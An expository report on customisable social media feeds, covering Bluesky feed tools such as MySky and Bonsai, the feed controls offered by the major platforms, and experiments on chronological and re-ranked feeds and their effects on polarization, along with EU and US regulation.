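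A panel called "Why Am I Seeing This?" shows where each post came from and how much each part of the ranking contributed to its position. Bonsai's participants asked for almost exactly this. MySky did not yet accept written requests in September 2026, but Stray listed them as coming soon. A language model would score each post against the user's description, and MySky would add that score to the others in its weighted sum.

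MySky's makers cite evidence for its benefits from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which tested other rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit. One of the best of these, like MySky, made toxic posts less prominent, so it is reasonable to expect similar benefits from MySky. But the results may not carry over, because MySky's users chose the feed themselves and can change it, and Bluesky has different users from Facebook. *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms* (Stray, 2026), the latest statement of the project's aims, promises open science and reports no results.

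Bluesky would be a good place to run experiments on these feeds. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that independent researchers can change the ranking, the app or the moderation on an open network while people use it as normal. A service like MySky could randomly give new users different starting weights and compare the groups after two months. The same method could test a feed that ranks posts by Schwartz's values and has access to every public post.

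### Rules, likes and a chatbot

Before language models, people who wanted their own feed had to write rules. SkyFeed and Graze, two tools for building Bluesky feeds, let them combine keywords, accounts and filters without programming. Graze reports that some users' rule sets exceed 50,000 lines. Its machines check every new post against the rules of every feed, which came to about five trillion checks in a year. A Bonsai participant with long experience of such tools said it would have taken them hours to build what Bonsai made in five minutes.

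Most feeds of this kind show everyone the same posts. Greenwood and Garg explain in *Paper Skygest* (2026) that personalised feeds are harder to build. The paper describes a feed that shows academics what the people they follow post about research papers.

A few people instead train a model on their own likes. Adam Wiggins did this and was delighted with the result, but he found that likes are often social gestures and had to unlearn the habit of liking posts out of politeness. Bonsai avoids this problem by not counting likes.

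Bluesky has its own app, Attie, for requesting feeds in writing. In *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds*, Sarah Perez of TechCrunch describes people building feeds by typing commands as they would to a chatbot. Attie also uses what they have posted and liked. By 31 March 2026, 142,695 Bluesky users had blocked Attie's account and 2,259 had followed it, according to MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app*. Many of the blocks probably came from shared lists that block AI accounts automatically, so the counts are weak evidence of what people who tried Attie thought of it.

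### How many people use custom feeds

According to Willison, the For You feed had around 72,000 users in April 2026, when Bluesky had about a million daily users. MySky had more than 60,000 daily users by the end of August, which would be about 6% of Bluesky's daily users if that total had not changed much since April. The two feeds' user counts can't be added, because many people may use both and Willison doesn't say how often For You's users open it.

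Six per cent is a lot for an optional third-party feature, since people rarely use recommender controls. But opening a feed takes only one tap, and the number of daily users doesn't measure how many have ever moved a slider.

bskycheck's *Top Bluesky custom feeds this week* put For You first in November 2026, with 53,800 likes in total, though likes are a poorer guide to popularity than user numbers because people can like a feed once and never return. So even where people can choose almost any ranking they want, one of the most popular feeds infers their taste from their behaviour without asking them. For You does give users better explanations than most commercial feeds do. Its *Most Liked Custom Feed on Bluesky* offers a tool that shows which of a user's own likes led to a given post.

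### Sentences, sliders and questionnaires

Users can express far more in writing than with sliders. Of the 36 feeds that people built with Bonsai, 23 specified a format, such as links to research papers. Sixteen set conditions on who was posting, and 14 on language or place. Hardly any of these criteria are basic human values, so none of the nineteen sliders would have helped. A sentence can also set conditions that a weighted sum of values can't, such as "posts about caring for relatives, but only from people who do it".

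Some of this is lost when the software turns the sentence into settings. Someone who asks Bonsai for "mostly dogs and a little Arsenal" will probably end up with dogs strongly preferred and Arsenal preferred. This ranks dogs above Arsenal but doesn't set how much of each appears in the feed. One participant asked for no repetitive posts, but Bonsai can't identify them because it scores each post separately.

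A slider's label can be vague even though its setting is exact. Setting "caring" to 0.75 can bring up a report from a war zone. A written request lets users say which kind of caring they mean, but often they don't know. One Bonsai participant wanted to avoid posts by people recommending tools, as distinct from advertisements, but couldn't define them. Another tried to describe their sense of humour and found it "pretty hard to do". Several wanted to point to examples instead.

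Research on other systems suggests that describing a feed in words is a good way to start. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, cited by El Malki and colleagues, people built personal content filters by labelling examples, writing rules or instructing a language model. Written instructions quickly produced filters that worked well. The Bonsai study found that maintaining a feed is harder. By contrast, answering a 57-question questionnaire is tedious at first, but people only have to do it once, and their values in life change slowly. Their answers may still not describe the feed they want, as with the nurse who reads about football after her shift.

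Feng and colleagues proposed a middle way in 2024 with "teachable" feeds, which people correct as they read. El Malki and colleagues review work on teachable systems in which people were most willing to give feedback when it took little effort and had a visible effect. Bonsai's participants wanted the same thing, and one imagined telling the feed that they had been seeing too much of something and having it rewrite its own instructions.

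Written requests also cost more to serve. A platform needs to label each post for values only once, but a request such as "funny, but not mean" requires a new judgement of each post for each person who asks. El Malki and colleagues therefore doubt that a large platform would adopt Bonsai's design unchanged, and expect cheaper models to do most of the ranking.

Whichever method people use, they need a way to tell whether it worked. *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds* (2025) notes how hard it is to steer a system that learns only from behaviour. A written request is easier to check, because users can compare each post with what they wrote. Several of Bonsai's participants did this and could trace most posts to something they had asked for. But they could check only the posts they saw, so they would not have known if GPT-4o had scored a good post 0 because it mistook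 a joke for politics. One participant asked to see how many posts the system had found and how many it had dropped at each step, which would help a little.

People also tend to find a match when they know what to look for. The slider experiments avoided this by not telling participants which feed was theirs, but nobody tested Bonsai's users this way. An easy test would be to show people one feed built from their own request and another built from a stranger's, and ask which is theirs.

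## Controls that the large platforms offer

The largest platforms now accept written requests too. Meta announced on 13 October 2026 that Facebook users could describe in their own words what they want to see, and Threads, Meta's rival to X, has accepted such requests since February. Instagram and TikTok let users turn topics up or down. From what the companies have explained, these controls add the user's wishes to an engagement ranking and otherwise leave it unchanged.

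Unfollowing accounts gives users less control over their feeds than it used to. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, wrote in a statement reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* that the big apps now fill their main feeds largely with posts from accounts that users never chose. TikTok worked this way from the start, YouTube changed in 2016, and X and Threads followed in 2023. A user who is tired of cooking videos from strangers cannot remove them by unfollowing anyone, and needs another way to see fewer of them.

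### What users can change

Instagram's control, Your Algorithm, opens with a list of topics that Instagram thinks the user cares about. The user can add and remove topics or ask for more or less of them. According to Social Media Today, users can also tap a topic to see sample videos and check what it covers. The control launched for Reels, Instagram's short videos, in December 2025. Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* reports that it has also covered the main feed and the Explore page since June 2026.

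On Threads, a user can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* explains that the request changes the feed for three days, and that anyone who reposts it applies it to their own feed too. Some requests are awkward to make in public. For example, someone who wants fewer posts about pregnancy may prefer to keep the reason private. In June 2026 Threads added Your Algo, which lets users make the same kind of request privately and choose whether it lasts one, three or seven days.

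Facebook's control, which has the same name as Instagram's, lets users edit a list of interests that Facebook has inferred from their activity, or type what they want into a chatbot. According to *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026), a language model interprets the text, Meta combines the instructions with its existing signals, and recommendations can change within the same session. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that a newly added interest gets extra weight for a limited period.

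TikTok's Manage Topics, launched in 2024, has sliders for broad topics such as sports, travel, humour and current affairs. TikTok also lets users filter out words, and since 2025 it has automatically added related words to the filter, so blocking "remodeling" also blocks "renovation".

X users can press "not interested" on a post, mute words or accounts, or switch from the For You feed to the Following feed. YouTube users can press "Not interested" on a video or "Don't recommend channel", and can delete videos from their watch history so that YouTube stops basing recommendations on them.

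| Control | What the user enters | What it changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, Your Algorithm | Topics to add, remove, raise or lower | Recommendations in the feed, Reels and Explore | The user doesn't choose a period |
| Threads, Dear Algo | A public written request | How much of a topic appears | Three days |
| Threads, Your Algo | A private written request | How much of a topic appears | One, three or seven days |
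| Facebook, Your Algorithm | Topics, or a written request | The weight of an interest, alongside existing signals | Extra weight for a limited period |
| TikTok, Manage Topics | A slider for each topic | How much of a topic appears | Until the user moves the slider |
| TikTok, keyword filters | Words to avoid | Removes posts with those or related words | Until the user removes the word |
| X and YouTube, "not interested" | A press on one item | Predictions for similar items | No fixed period |

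Meta's *User Control*, a list updated in March 2026, includes several blunter controls. Users can hide suggested posts whose captions or hashtags contain chosen words (Meta's example is a vegetarian who blocks "steak"), stop all suggested posts for 30 days, or choose whether the apps recommend political content.

### When behaviour and instructions disagree

X removes posts with muted words before scoring, so high predicted engagement can't bring them back. Pressing "not interested" has a much weaker effect because it only feeds into X's predictions, which later clicks on similar posts can change.

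A request on Threads seems to work more like a temporary bonus. Meta hasn't published the formula, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a podcast post has a predicted engagement score of 0.10 and a basketball post has 0.25, and a request for podcasts adds 0.20 for three days. The podcast post ranks first with 0.30 until the bonus ends. If the user has ignored the podcasts, the post's score then drops back to 0.10 and the basketball post ranks first again. If the user has played several, the podcast post's score may have risen to, say, 0.28 without the bonus, which keeps it ahead.

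TechYes' *Meta threads dear algo algorithm*, which reproduces a report from The Verge, likewise advises users to interact with the new content if they want to see it for longer. The request changes the feed temporarily, and the user's behaviour then determines whether the change lasts. This is reasonable for someone who wants more podcasts, but it works badly for someone who wants less of something, because people can't show a lack of interest in posts they never see. Three days without posts about a stressful trial give the system little new evidence, so its old predictions may bring those posts back when the request expires.

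Meta has for years treated users' explicit requests about their feeds as temporary. Its *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) introduced the buttons "Show more" and "Show less", later renamed "Interested" and "Not interested". MediaPost's *New Updates Give Facebook Users More Control Over Their Feed* explained at the time that pressing one temporarily changed the rank of that post and similar ones. Meta also acknowledged that users sometimes like a post and then ask to see less like it. A model trained on both button presses and ordinary interactions such as likes will learn mostly from the interactions, because they supply billions of training examples and far fewer people press the buttons.

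Trattner, who studies news recommenders, thinks companies should treat some instructions as corrections that users' later behaviour can't undo. Trattner imagines someone who reads about an illness for two weeks because a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing posts about the illness. If this person asks for a month without it, reading one related article should not cancel the request. Platforms could still adjust softer requests to "show less" based on behaviour, as long as they explain the difference. Trattner also wants platforms to say what will replace a removed topic.

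It may sometimes be reasonable to let users' behaviour override their settings. People forget old settings, and a user who blocked football after a bad season may be glad to see it again when the team improves. A temporary block handles this better than a permanent one, provided the user chooses how long it lasts, as Your Algo allows. But seven days is short for somebody avoiding a subject because of a bereavement.

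Instagram also has a reset that clears recommendations and lets users review the accounts they follow. Trattner notes that personalisation starts again with the next interactions, so a reset does not prevent an unwanted interest from returning later.

### Topics are easier to offer than values

Most of these controls work by topic. A user can raise "family" but can't easily ask for posts about caring for relatives rather than videos of family pranks. TikTok's sliders have the same limit, since someone who raises "current affairs" can't choose whether the posts explain events or express anger about them.

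Written requests could specify more than a topic. Ammon News gives the example of a request for less stressful news, which also specifies a tone. A Facebook user could probably ask for "posts where people help each other", which is close to the value that Schwartz calls caring, but it is unclear whether Facebook would understand the request and act on it. Bonsai's users could compare each post with their written preferences, whereas Facebook weighs a user's request against signals that the user can't see.

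Some platforms already score qualities that users can't adjust. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* lists "how informative a post is" among the system's predictions, and a language model generates a signal for it. People who could choose from all 78 of Alexandria's values raised "knowledge, informativeness" most often. Instagram therefore seems to have part of what it would need for an "informative" slider, though its label may not match what users mean by the word.

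### Do the controls work?

Outsiders know very little about what the newer controls do to a feed. Cameron Moy, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, reviewed the controls on the five platforms most popular with American teenagers: YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook. The Annenberg School for Communication summarised the review in November 2026 in *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media*. Moy found nine common types of control, but they varied widely between platforms and were quite limited. Moy wrote that there is "little understanding" of how platforms label content and how the tools change feeds. A list of controls can't settle either point, because a platform can offer a slider that has no effect on the feed.

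YouTube's buttons have had more scrutiny. In 2022 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported on an experiment in which about 23,000 volunteers installed an extension that put a "stop recommending" button on videos. Pressing the button sent YouTube one kind of feedback or none, depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group. Mozilla then checked how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones. Compared with sending no feedback, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, deleting a video from the watch history 29%, a dislike 12%, and "Not interested" 11%.

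Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) found a far larger effect in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. Their automated accounts each watched many videos on one topic, then tried one method of getting rid of it. Pressing "Not interested" worked best, removing on average 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page.

Differences in method help explain the gap between 11% and 88%. The automated accounts did nothing but press the button repeatedly, while Mozilla's volunteers carried on watching YouTube as usual. The study with automated accounts counted recommendations on a topic, which is easier than judging their similarity to one rejected video, as Mozilla's study did. The button probably works when a user is persistent and their behaviour doesn't contradict it, but few people are that persistent. The study with automated accounts also included a survey of 300 American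 users, 44% of whom did not know that "Not interested" existed.

Neither experiment tested controls that accept written requests, but the method with automated accounts would work well for them. Researchers could give pairs of accounts the same history, have one of each pair ask for less of a topic, and count the topic's posts in both feeds every day. They could keep counting after the request expired to see whether the topic returns, and have some accounts watch a few related videos while the request is active to see whether behaviour overrides it. Trattner proposes similar tests, and adds that people should be able to understand the feed that replaces the old one. Asking users whether they feel in control would be a poor substitute, because in the earlier experiment, controls with random effects made people more satisfied.

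### The chronological feed

The simplest control sorts posts by time instead of using the platform's ranking. Meta's apps let users switch to recent posts from accounts they follow. Users don't have to describe any preferences, and they can easily check the order. But a chronological feed favours accounts that post often. Its content also depends on whom the user follows, which earlier recommendations may have influenced.

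In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues tested switching users in both directions between X's algorithmic and chronological feeds. They recruited American users through the survey company YouGov, asked which feed they already used, and randomly assigned them to one of the two. Participants were paid to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, roughly three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, X's default, before the study. About 85% said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

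The researchers could therefore compare people who turned the algorithm on with others who stayed chronological, and people who turned it off with others who kept it. The differences, in percentage points, were:

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
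| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Only the differences in the first column are statistically significant. On an index of all the policy and news questions, turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, a small shift. Turning it off moved them by 0.02, which could easily be chance. The group that could turn it off was about three times as large, so the researchers would probably have detected an opposite effect of the same size.

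Neither change affected partisanship or affective polarization. Estimates for an index combining the two were within 0.01 standard deviations of zero. People's opinions about Trump's legal troubles could shift without a detectable change in how they felt about the two parties.

The researchers also used a browser extension to compare the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the chronological feed to 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts barely changed (32.0% and 33.0%). Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%, and posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Among the political posts Democrats saw, the algorithm raised the conservative share from 5.4% to 9.3%, though Epstein and colleagues' results suggest that much of this conservative material may have clashed with their values.

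Gauthier and colleagues think the effects are lopsided because the algorithm changes whom people follow. Participants who turned it on were more likely to follow conservative activists, and even their chronological feeds then contained more conservative posts. Someone who later turned the algorithm off would still follow those accounts. This explanation fits the data, but the evidence on feeds at the end of the experiment comes from the 599 people who ran the extension then. The two groups also differed from the start, because people on the chronological feed had chosen it. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not remove the lopsidedness, but other traits, such as a wish for control, could affect both the choice of feed and the response to it.

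The press release for the study, Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), slightly overstates the evidence when it says the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed. The experiment assigned each person to one feed, so it never turned the algorithm on and then off for the same person. The researchers inferred persistence from the lack of change among long-standing users of the algorithm.

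An earlier and larger experiment tested only the change to a chronological feed. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to move randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users off the default ranking for three months. People spent less time on the platforms, and the political content in their feeds changed substantially, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reviews this work and reports that Facebook's algorithmic feed contained more uncivil posts and fewer posts from moderate sources.

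In both experiments, switching off the ranking had no detectable political effect, whether on Facebook, Instagram or X. Meta's ranking may still have influenced participants before the 2020 experiment, because they had already used it, many of them for years. Turning on Facebook's ranking might not move people to the right as turning on X's did, because the platforms carry different posts and X's owner had changed the company a good deal by 2023.

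In their own audit of X, Wang and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed contained less news than the chronological feed, and that its news sources were less extreme, less aligned with the user's politics and slightly more reliable. They followed 243 users for three weeks in late 2023. After a week of ordinary use, an extension restricted each person to one feed for a week and the other for the next, in random order. The researchers had correctly predicted that the algorithmic feed would contain less news, but they had expected that news to be more partisan, more extreme and less reliable.

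These findings are compatible with Gauthier's. Wang and colleagues judged news by its source, so they would not count an activist's angry post that didn't link to a news site. A ranked feed can contain milder news outlets, show them less often, and fill the space with posts from activists and entertainers. A user who switches to the chronological feed to escape outrage may therefore see fewer activists but more partisan news.

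### What people prefer

According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans in 2026 preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% algorithmic ones.

By comparison, 76% of Gauthier's participants were using X's algorithmic feed before the experiment. The samples and years differ, but a gap this large suggests that many people who say they prefer a chronological feed don't use one. Some may never have found the setting. Others may like the idea of a chronological feed more than the feed itself, which fills up with posts from the most active accounts. The heaviest users' preference is also hard to interpret. They may use social media more because they like the posts the algorithm selects, or they may have grown used to them through heavy use.

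### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users a legal right to some of these controls. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. A platform that offers several ways of ordering posts must let users choose between them directly where the posts appear. Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option for each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour.

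Neither article requires platforms to rank posts by users' values, accept written requests or offer a complete reset. Article 38 doesn't require a chronological feed either, so a platform could comply by offering a list of the country's most popular posts that isn't tailored to the user. Such a list would still favour whatever provokes the most engagement.

In the Netherlands, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned people to the personalised feed after they had chosen another. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the choice of feed easier for Dutch users to reach and to keep the feed they chose, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. Meta said it would appeal. The order came from a private lawsuit under the Act rather than from the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms.

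The Commission's 2025 guidelines go further for children, recommending complete and permanent resets and feedback buttons with swift, direct and lasting effects. Trattner notes that the guidelines are voluntary but that the Commission draws on them when it assesses whether platforms protect minors as the Act requires. The Commission is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act that could cover unfair personalisation for users of all ages.

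In the United States, the proposed Filter Bubble Transparency Act would have required large platforms to let users switch easily between an "opaque" algorithm, which uses data such as history and location, and an "input-transparent" one. Tech Policy Press' *The Case for Mandating Finer-Grained Control Over Social Media Algorithms* criticises the bill for giving users only a switch and for not requiring platforms to explain their algorithms or offer a chronological feed.

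The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2025), a research centre on technology policy, objects to chronological mandates for a different reason, arguing in a commentary that they don't address how to design recommenders around people's long-term interests. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* describes the institute's model bill, which would require platforms to let users state their preferences and to take "all reasonable steps" to make the feed consistent with them. The requirement would cover values as well as topics. But courts or regulators would have to decide whether a feed is consistent with a request like "less stressful news", which would be much harder than checking whether a switch works.

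Australia may soon provide a large test of the simpler approach. *The push to stop algorithms controlling social media feeds has begun* (Bradbury, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the country was proposing a law to give people a choice over what fills their feeds. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) described the plan as a switch to chronological defaults. A default would reach everyone who leaves the settings alone, while an optional chronological feed would mostly reach people who look for it. The X experiment suggests existing users' political views would change little over the first weeks. New users might be affected more because they have not yet built a list of accounts from the algorithm's suggestions.

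## Whether re-ranking reduces exposure to conflict

In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, switching off X's ranking did not change how people felt about the opposing party. In two experiments during the 2024 US election campaign, researchers moved, replaced or added particular posts in people's feeds, and reported a small fall in affective polarization each time. Participants in both agreed to let an extension change their feeds, but the researchers decided what a better feed would contain. The results therefore don't show what users would choose or how a feed of their own choosing would affect them.

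*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that Twitter's engagement ranking amplified posts hostile to political opponents, which gave reason to expect that re-ranking would have some effect. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), Chenyan Jia and colleagues developed the method used in the first experiment. They followed the procedure that Bernstein and colleagues describe, and the language model rated posts about as consistently as trained annotators did. People who read a feed re-ranked by these ratings felt less hostile toward the other party. But the researchers had assembled that feed themselves, so the next step was to test the method on feeds that people actually used.

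### How the researchers identified hostile posts

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did this on X. The journal Science published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Their browser extension sent each batch of posts to a server, which sorted them in three steps:

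1. A small, fast model picked out the political posts, including news and posts about social issues.
2. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, checked each political post for eight attitudes.
3. The server classed a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them.

Three of the attitudes involve breaking democratic rules: support for undemocratic practices, undemocratic candidates and partisan violence. The other five are dislike of the other party's supporters, unwillingness to have contact with them, distrust of people in general, opposition to cooperation between the parties, and scepticism about facts that favour the other side.

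Before the researchers changed anything, 32% of the posts that participants saw were political, and a third of those (about one in ten of all posts) were hostile.

### Ten days on X

The team recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose For You feed was at least 5% political. Of these, 1,256 completed the study in July and August 2024. Their feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension altered the feeds of a randomly chosen half of the participants.

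There were two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In the first, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed. It set the number of places by multiplying the post's position by the number of hostile attitudes it expressed, then by ten. For example, a post that X had ranked third and that expressed four of the attitudes dropped 120 places. The median participant saw 94 posts a day, and few people would have scrolled that far. Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% compared with the control group.

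In the second experiment, with 529 people, the extension added about 11 hostile posts a day, which raised exposure by 23%. It took them from the previous day's 100 most hostile posts in the feeds of other participants who supported the same party.

Participants rated their feelings on scales from 0 to 100, both in a survey the day after the experiment and in short questionnaires that appeared among the posts. The table gives the differences from the control groups, with 95% confidence intervals:

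| Outcome | Hostile posts pushed down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, day after | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth toward the other party, while scrolling | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger, while scrolling | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |
| Sadness, while scrolling | −3.7 (−6.4 to −0.9) | +4.4 (1.0 to 7.8) |

The intervals for the day after are wide, and each comes close to including zero. Either result alone would be fairly weak evidence, but together they are more convincing because the two experiments used separate groups of people and moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. The team detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans.

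Participants' guesses about the purpose of the study probably don't explain the results. In the final survey, 74% said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience, and others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made.

Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) compares the two-point shift to about three years of change in the American population. The comparison shows how large the effect was but not how long it lasts, because the national change built up over years, while the researchers measured the shift one day after a week of altered feeds. The study also took place during an unusual summer, when a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump and Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race. Hostile posts might have less effect in a quieter month.

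### Moods and time on the site

The effects on anger and sadness appeared only in the questionnaires within the feed. The next day's survey, which asked how often people had felt various emotions while reading social media that week, showed no significant change. The extension placed its questionnaires right next to where it had added or removed a hostile post, so they recorded an immediate reaction. Neither experiment made people calmer or more excited.

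A platform would also want to know whether people used X less. The 2024 draft reported no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, the published version found that people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, but liked or reposted a slightly larger share of what they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports the fall in time and likes.

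A modest loss of engagement fits an earlier experiment on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) hid toxic posts from randomly chosen users for six weeks. These users spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements.

People may like a site more even if they use it less. Northwestern University (2026) reports that in an experiment on Bluesky, a feed designed to limit extreme content showed people fewer toxic and morally outraged posts than an engagement-based feed. After the election, the feed's users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. They also judged more accurately how acceptable others found it to post toxic content.

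### Five rankers on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such effects last for months and occur on more than one platform. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit to a control group or one of five rankers. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Three of the rankers came from a competition among researchers, and the organisers chose the other two, which use Google's Perspective API.

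**Uprank Bridging** reorders posts and comments without adding or removing any. It moves up those with qualities that MySky classifies as constructive, such as reasoning and compassion, and those that mention shared interests.

**Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** rewards the same qualities but, like MySky, penalises toxicity and moral outrage, along with threats and fearmongering.

Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of the posts in a feed with posts that contradict what people expect of each party, for example posts about a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for slavery, or about Texas producing more solar energy than California. GPT-4o selects the new posts and screens out conspiracy theories and posts written to provoke outrage. The ranker also uses each user's survey answers to find posts in which a source the user usually agrees with takes a position the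 user doesn't share.

Diverse Approval comes closest to the usual meaning of bridging. It replaces every post about politics or social issues with one that both sides should like. GPT-4o-mini predicts, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find a post. The post qualifies if both predicted scores are at least 3. The researchers did not systematically check these predictions against the views of real Republicans and Democrats.

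Add News leaves existing posts in place and adds articles from 95 outlets that two rating services consider reliable. Half the articles come from moderate outlets, a quarter from the left and a quarter from the right. The ranker picks stories similar to what the user already reads about, and the added articles make up at most 15% of the feed.

### What changed and what did not

Affective polarization fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five rankers. The index used to measure it combines people's warmth toward each party with how comfortable they would be having friends who support it. The gap in warmth between people's own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 points, from an average of around 40.

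The rankers differed in their effects. Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the usual 5% level:

| Ranker | Polarization (standard deviations) | Reported experience (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
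| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Only two rankers reduced polarization significantly on their own. The two Perspective rankers did not differ significantly from each other, and Add News had an equally large effect without deliberately demoting any posts. The results therefore don't show that promoting constructive posts does little unless a ranker also demotes toxic ones.

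Reported experience worsened overall by 0.038 standard deviations. This index is based on whether people said they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world on each platform. Challenging Stereotypes and Add News account for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest this is because news is often upsetting, people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and both rankers show posts from accounts the user never followed. People might mind such posts less if they had asked for them, but the experiment can't show this.

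The paper's headline figures show time spent falling by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rising by 0.32 on X. The paper presents these as averages over all five rankers, but they almost exactly match its figures for the two Perspective rankers. A simple average of the five X results in the table would be about +0.13. The other three rankers started a month later, so the statistical model may have had no suitable control days for them, which could explain the discrepancy. The headline figure for X also doesn't show that Diverse Approval reduced time there by half a minute a day.

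The Prosocial Ranking Challenge titled its announcement *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a claim that fits X better than Facebook or Reddit. Even for X, the evidence conflicts. People spent more time on X when the Challenge ranked toxic posts lower, but less time when Piccardi and colleagues did the same with hostile posts. The Challenge's ranker also raised constructive posts and re-ordered replies, which might have encouraged people to stay.

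Several outcomes did not change significantly:

- well-being
- empathy with the other party's supporters
- support for partisan violence
- beliefs about how far the other side supports violence
- the ability to tell true news headlines from false ones

The last result is surprising for Add News, which was meant to inform people. General trust in other people did rise, by 1.7 points out of 100. Unlike those in Piccardi's experiment, the questionnaires within the feed showed no effect on anger or on feelings about the other party, but relatively few people answered them.

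### How much the numbers can support

The 1.5 points reported by Stray and colleagues and the 2.1 points reported by Piccardi and colleagues measure different things, although Stray and colleagues describe them as similar. Piccardi's final survey asked only about warmth toward the other party, according to the data files for *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Stray's figure is the change in the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other, and roughly half of it seems to come from people feeling cooler toward their own. Warmth toward the other party would then have risen by about 0.7 points, a third of Piccardi's effect. Some people would question whether liking one's own party less is an improvement.

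The smaller effect is unsurprising because the Challenge changed only a small part of what people saw. Its participants actively used the three platforms for an average of about 8.5 minutes a day on the computers where the extension ran. Piccardi's participants had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day, with a median of 19. Participants in the Challenge could also do up to 70% of their social media reading on phones, where feeds were unchanged. Changing those feeds too might have had a larger effect, but nobody knows whether the effect grows in proportion to the time people spend.

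Many participants dropped out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and make up the sample. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey in January. People left the treated and control groups at similar rates, so dropout probably didn't cause the difference between them. But dropout makes the results harder to generalise, because people who keep a research extension for months in return for a few small payments may not be typical users.

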